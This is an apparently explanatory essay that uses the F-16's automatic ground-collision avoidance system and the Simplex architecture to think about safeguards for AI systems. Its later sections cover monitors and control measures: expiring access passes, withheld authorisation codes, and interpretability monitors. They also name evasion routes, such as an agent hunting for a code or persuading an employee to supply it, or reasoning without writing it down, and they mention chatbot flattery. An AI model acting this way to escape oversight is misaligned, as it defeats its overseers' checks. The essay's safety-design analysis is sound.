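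By July 2020 the ground-collision avoidance program had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest total, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s carry two people. Experts decide afterwards whether an event counts as a save, and these organisations have reasons to be generous. But the program intervenes so late that few of these pilots could have recovered without it.

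AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The share of aircraft losses caused by ground collisions is less clear. AFRL attributed roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions in 2020, while Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article from the same laboratory, gives 26% of aircraft losses, perhaps for a different period or group of aircraft.

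Air Combat Command reports that in earlier testing the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries. This is modest by the standards of nuclear weapons but very good for a device that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, since even at that rate it would save 559 of every 560 aircraft.

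A needless recovery is more dangerous than a needless warning because it moves the aircraft. The F-16's older system only sounded an alarm, and it gave false calls to pull up, according to Fighter Sweep, a website written by pilots. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the new system, engineers kept adjusting its predictions, recoveries and height margins after 2010 to reduce needless activations. There appears to be no public figure for how many still occur. Pilots can override a recovery, which limits the harm from a needless one but also lets them cancel a necessary one by mistake.

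The ground-collision avoidance system does not detect other aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and AFRL has developed a combined system to prevent both kinds of collision. In 2020 the combined system still lacked a secure radio link fast enough for aircraft to share their positions.

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the navigation system and Auto GCAS both failed within the next half minute. The pilot was in cloud at low altitude, and two instruments gave conflicting readings of which way was up. The U.S. Air Force investigator concluded that the conflicting readings disoriented the pilot, who then lost control. The investigators never found the source of the electrical fault, which could have been in any device or stretch of wiring.

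A pilot needs automatic recovery in this kind of situation, but the fault that created the need also removed the protection. Auto GCAS can work whatever the cause of a dive, but only if that cause leaves its power, position data and controls intact. A weak link does not have this problem, because it needs no power to melt.

The crash has not deterred other air forces. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract to fit such a system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to start installing Auto GCAS on two of its jet types.

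### A simple controller behind a complex one

Auto GCAS lets the pilot, a complicated and unpredictable component, do almost anything. It takes over only when it is about to be too late for a simple manoeuvre to prevent a crash. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had worked out a general design of this kind, called Simplex, for software too complex to verify.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) begins with the task of sorting a list. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but cannot prove it for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely by letting it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checking in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The answer is always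 correct, even if the fast program is full of errors or is replaced by a person.

Few results are as easy to check as a sorted list. When a flight computer orders a small turn, it may be possible to tell whether the aircraft will still be recoverable afterwards, even if nobody can tell whether the turn is the best one. The recoverable region is the set of all situations from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, a monitor predicts the resulting situation. If it lies inside the region, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

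The proof of safety is short. The system starts inside the region. The monitor allows only commands that keep it there, and when it blocks one, the simple controller keeps the system there instead. So the system never leaves the region, however many commands the complex controller gives. The proof holds regardless of why a command was bad, whether the cause was a programming error, a flipped bit, a sign error or a saboteur.

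Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software was new and sophisticated, while a second, simpler controller used rules developed for the Boeing 747 that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to always fly in a way that allowed the older rules to take over.

The proof depends on three conditions that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex component must not be able to damage the monitor or the simple controller, the simple controller must act in time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed might occur. The F-16 in South Korea did not meet the third condition after it lost power.

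The monitor's prediction must also match the real machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so that the original design no longer works. In the dive example, suppose that wing damage limits the pull to 2.5 times gravity instead of four. The aircraft now needs about 920 metres to recover, even without a safety margin. A program that does not account for the damage would still wait until 690 metres, and the aircraft would hit the ground even though the program carried out its manoeuvre correctly. *RSimplex* proposes a design that copes with some physical failures as well as software ones.

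### Which AI failures have a boundary?

Engineers can define a nuclear detonation or a collision with the ground in physical terms and agree afterwards on whether it happened. Some harms from AI are like this, but many are not, as the examples in the table show.

| Possible harm | Measurable boundary | Simple safe response |
|---|---|---|
| An AI in a medical pump gives too much of a drug | dose per hour | stop the pump |
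| An agent in a test attacks a real company | any connection to the outside | block the connection |
| An agent empties a bank account | amount per day | hold the payment |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | none | unclear |
| A model gives subtly bad advice to a government | none | unclear |

For the first three, a small program outside the AI can enforce the limit, and it works the same way whether the AI has a reversed goal, a damaged weight or a bad prompt. Sha's examples include a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, so it would make little difference if an AI pressed the button instead.

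Even a measurable limit can fail to prevent the harm. An agent that may not transfer more than $10,000 a day could transfer $9,000 every day for a year. Ground-collision avoidance does not have this problem, because a crash cannot build up from small steps that each stay within the limit.

In the last two rows, a monitor can measure only the meaning of the text, and judging that may take a system about as complex as the one it watches. Auto GCAS waits until the last safe moment to intervene, but these two cases have no such moment. The chatbot's flattering answers do real harm together, but the 200th might matter no more than the first, so a designer would have no clear point at which to intervene.

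Unlike an aircraft in flight, many AI systems can safely stop. An agent that writes software, for example, can pause for an hour without hurting anyone. Designers can use this to build something like a weak link. Suppose an agent needs a digital pass to reach any other computer, and the pass expires every minute unless a working monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes or loses power, the agent loses its access within a minute, whereas the F-16 kept flying after its safeguard failed. The same approach would be dangerous for an AI that runs a power grid, where a sudden stop could cause a catastrophe.

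A unique signal is a harder safeguard to copy for AI. Developers could require a code for especially dangerous actions and keep it away from the AI, as Sandia keeps the unique signal out of the weapon. But the strong link was designed for fires and crashes, and the calculation that gave 1 in 17 million assumes that wrong signals arrive by chance. A capable agent might instead search other computers for the code or persuade an employee to supply it.

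### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

When a harm has no measurable boundary, developers are left trying to recognise dangerous intentions or reasoning. They usually do this by reading what a model writes, including the notes in which it works through a problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the current work of an Anthropic team that studies the inside of language models, Jack Lindsey (2026) warns that this may become less effective because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

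The alternative is to read the numbers that pass through the model while it works. Lindsey reports that translating these numbers into text is proving practical, and that such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in actual use. His team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

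These monitors share the main advantage of the other safeguards, because a monitor that can detect a model planning to deceive someone can do so whether a training error, a changed prompt or a faulty chip is responsible. But there is no proof like Sha's for these monitors, because nobody has defined a recoverable region for a model's thoughts or verified that a monitor would detect the model leaving it.

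The monitor may also be weakest after a corruption. Researchers develop it by studying a healthy model, and damage that changes the model's behaviour might also change what its internal numbers mean. The monitor would then resemble the recovery program in the aircraft with the damaged wing. Retraining on bad data could greatly reduce the monitor's accuracy, though a single flipped bit probably would not. Developers could test this by deliberately damaging copies of a model and checking whether the monitor still reads them correctly. They would also have to run the monitor on separate hardware so that one faulty chip could not affect both the monitor and the model.

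False alarms limit how much a company can let such a monitor do by itself. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, one of them dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It will probably catch the dangerous action, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take a person more than 80 hours. Blocking them all automatically would interrupt a lot of useful work, and making the monitor less sensitive would let more dangerous actions through. Auto GCAS avoids most of this problem by waiting until a crash is nearly certain, but it may not be possible to be that certain of an AI's intentions until after the harm is done.
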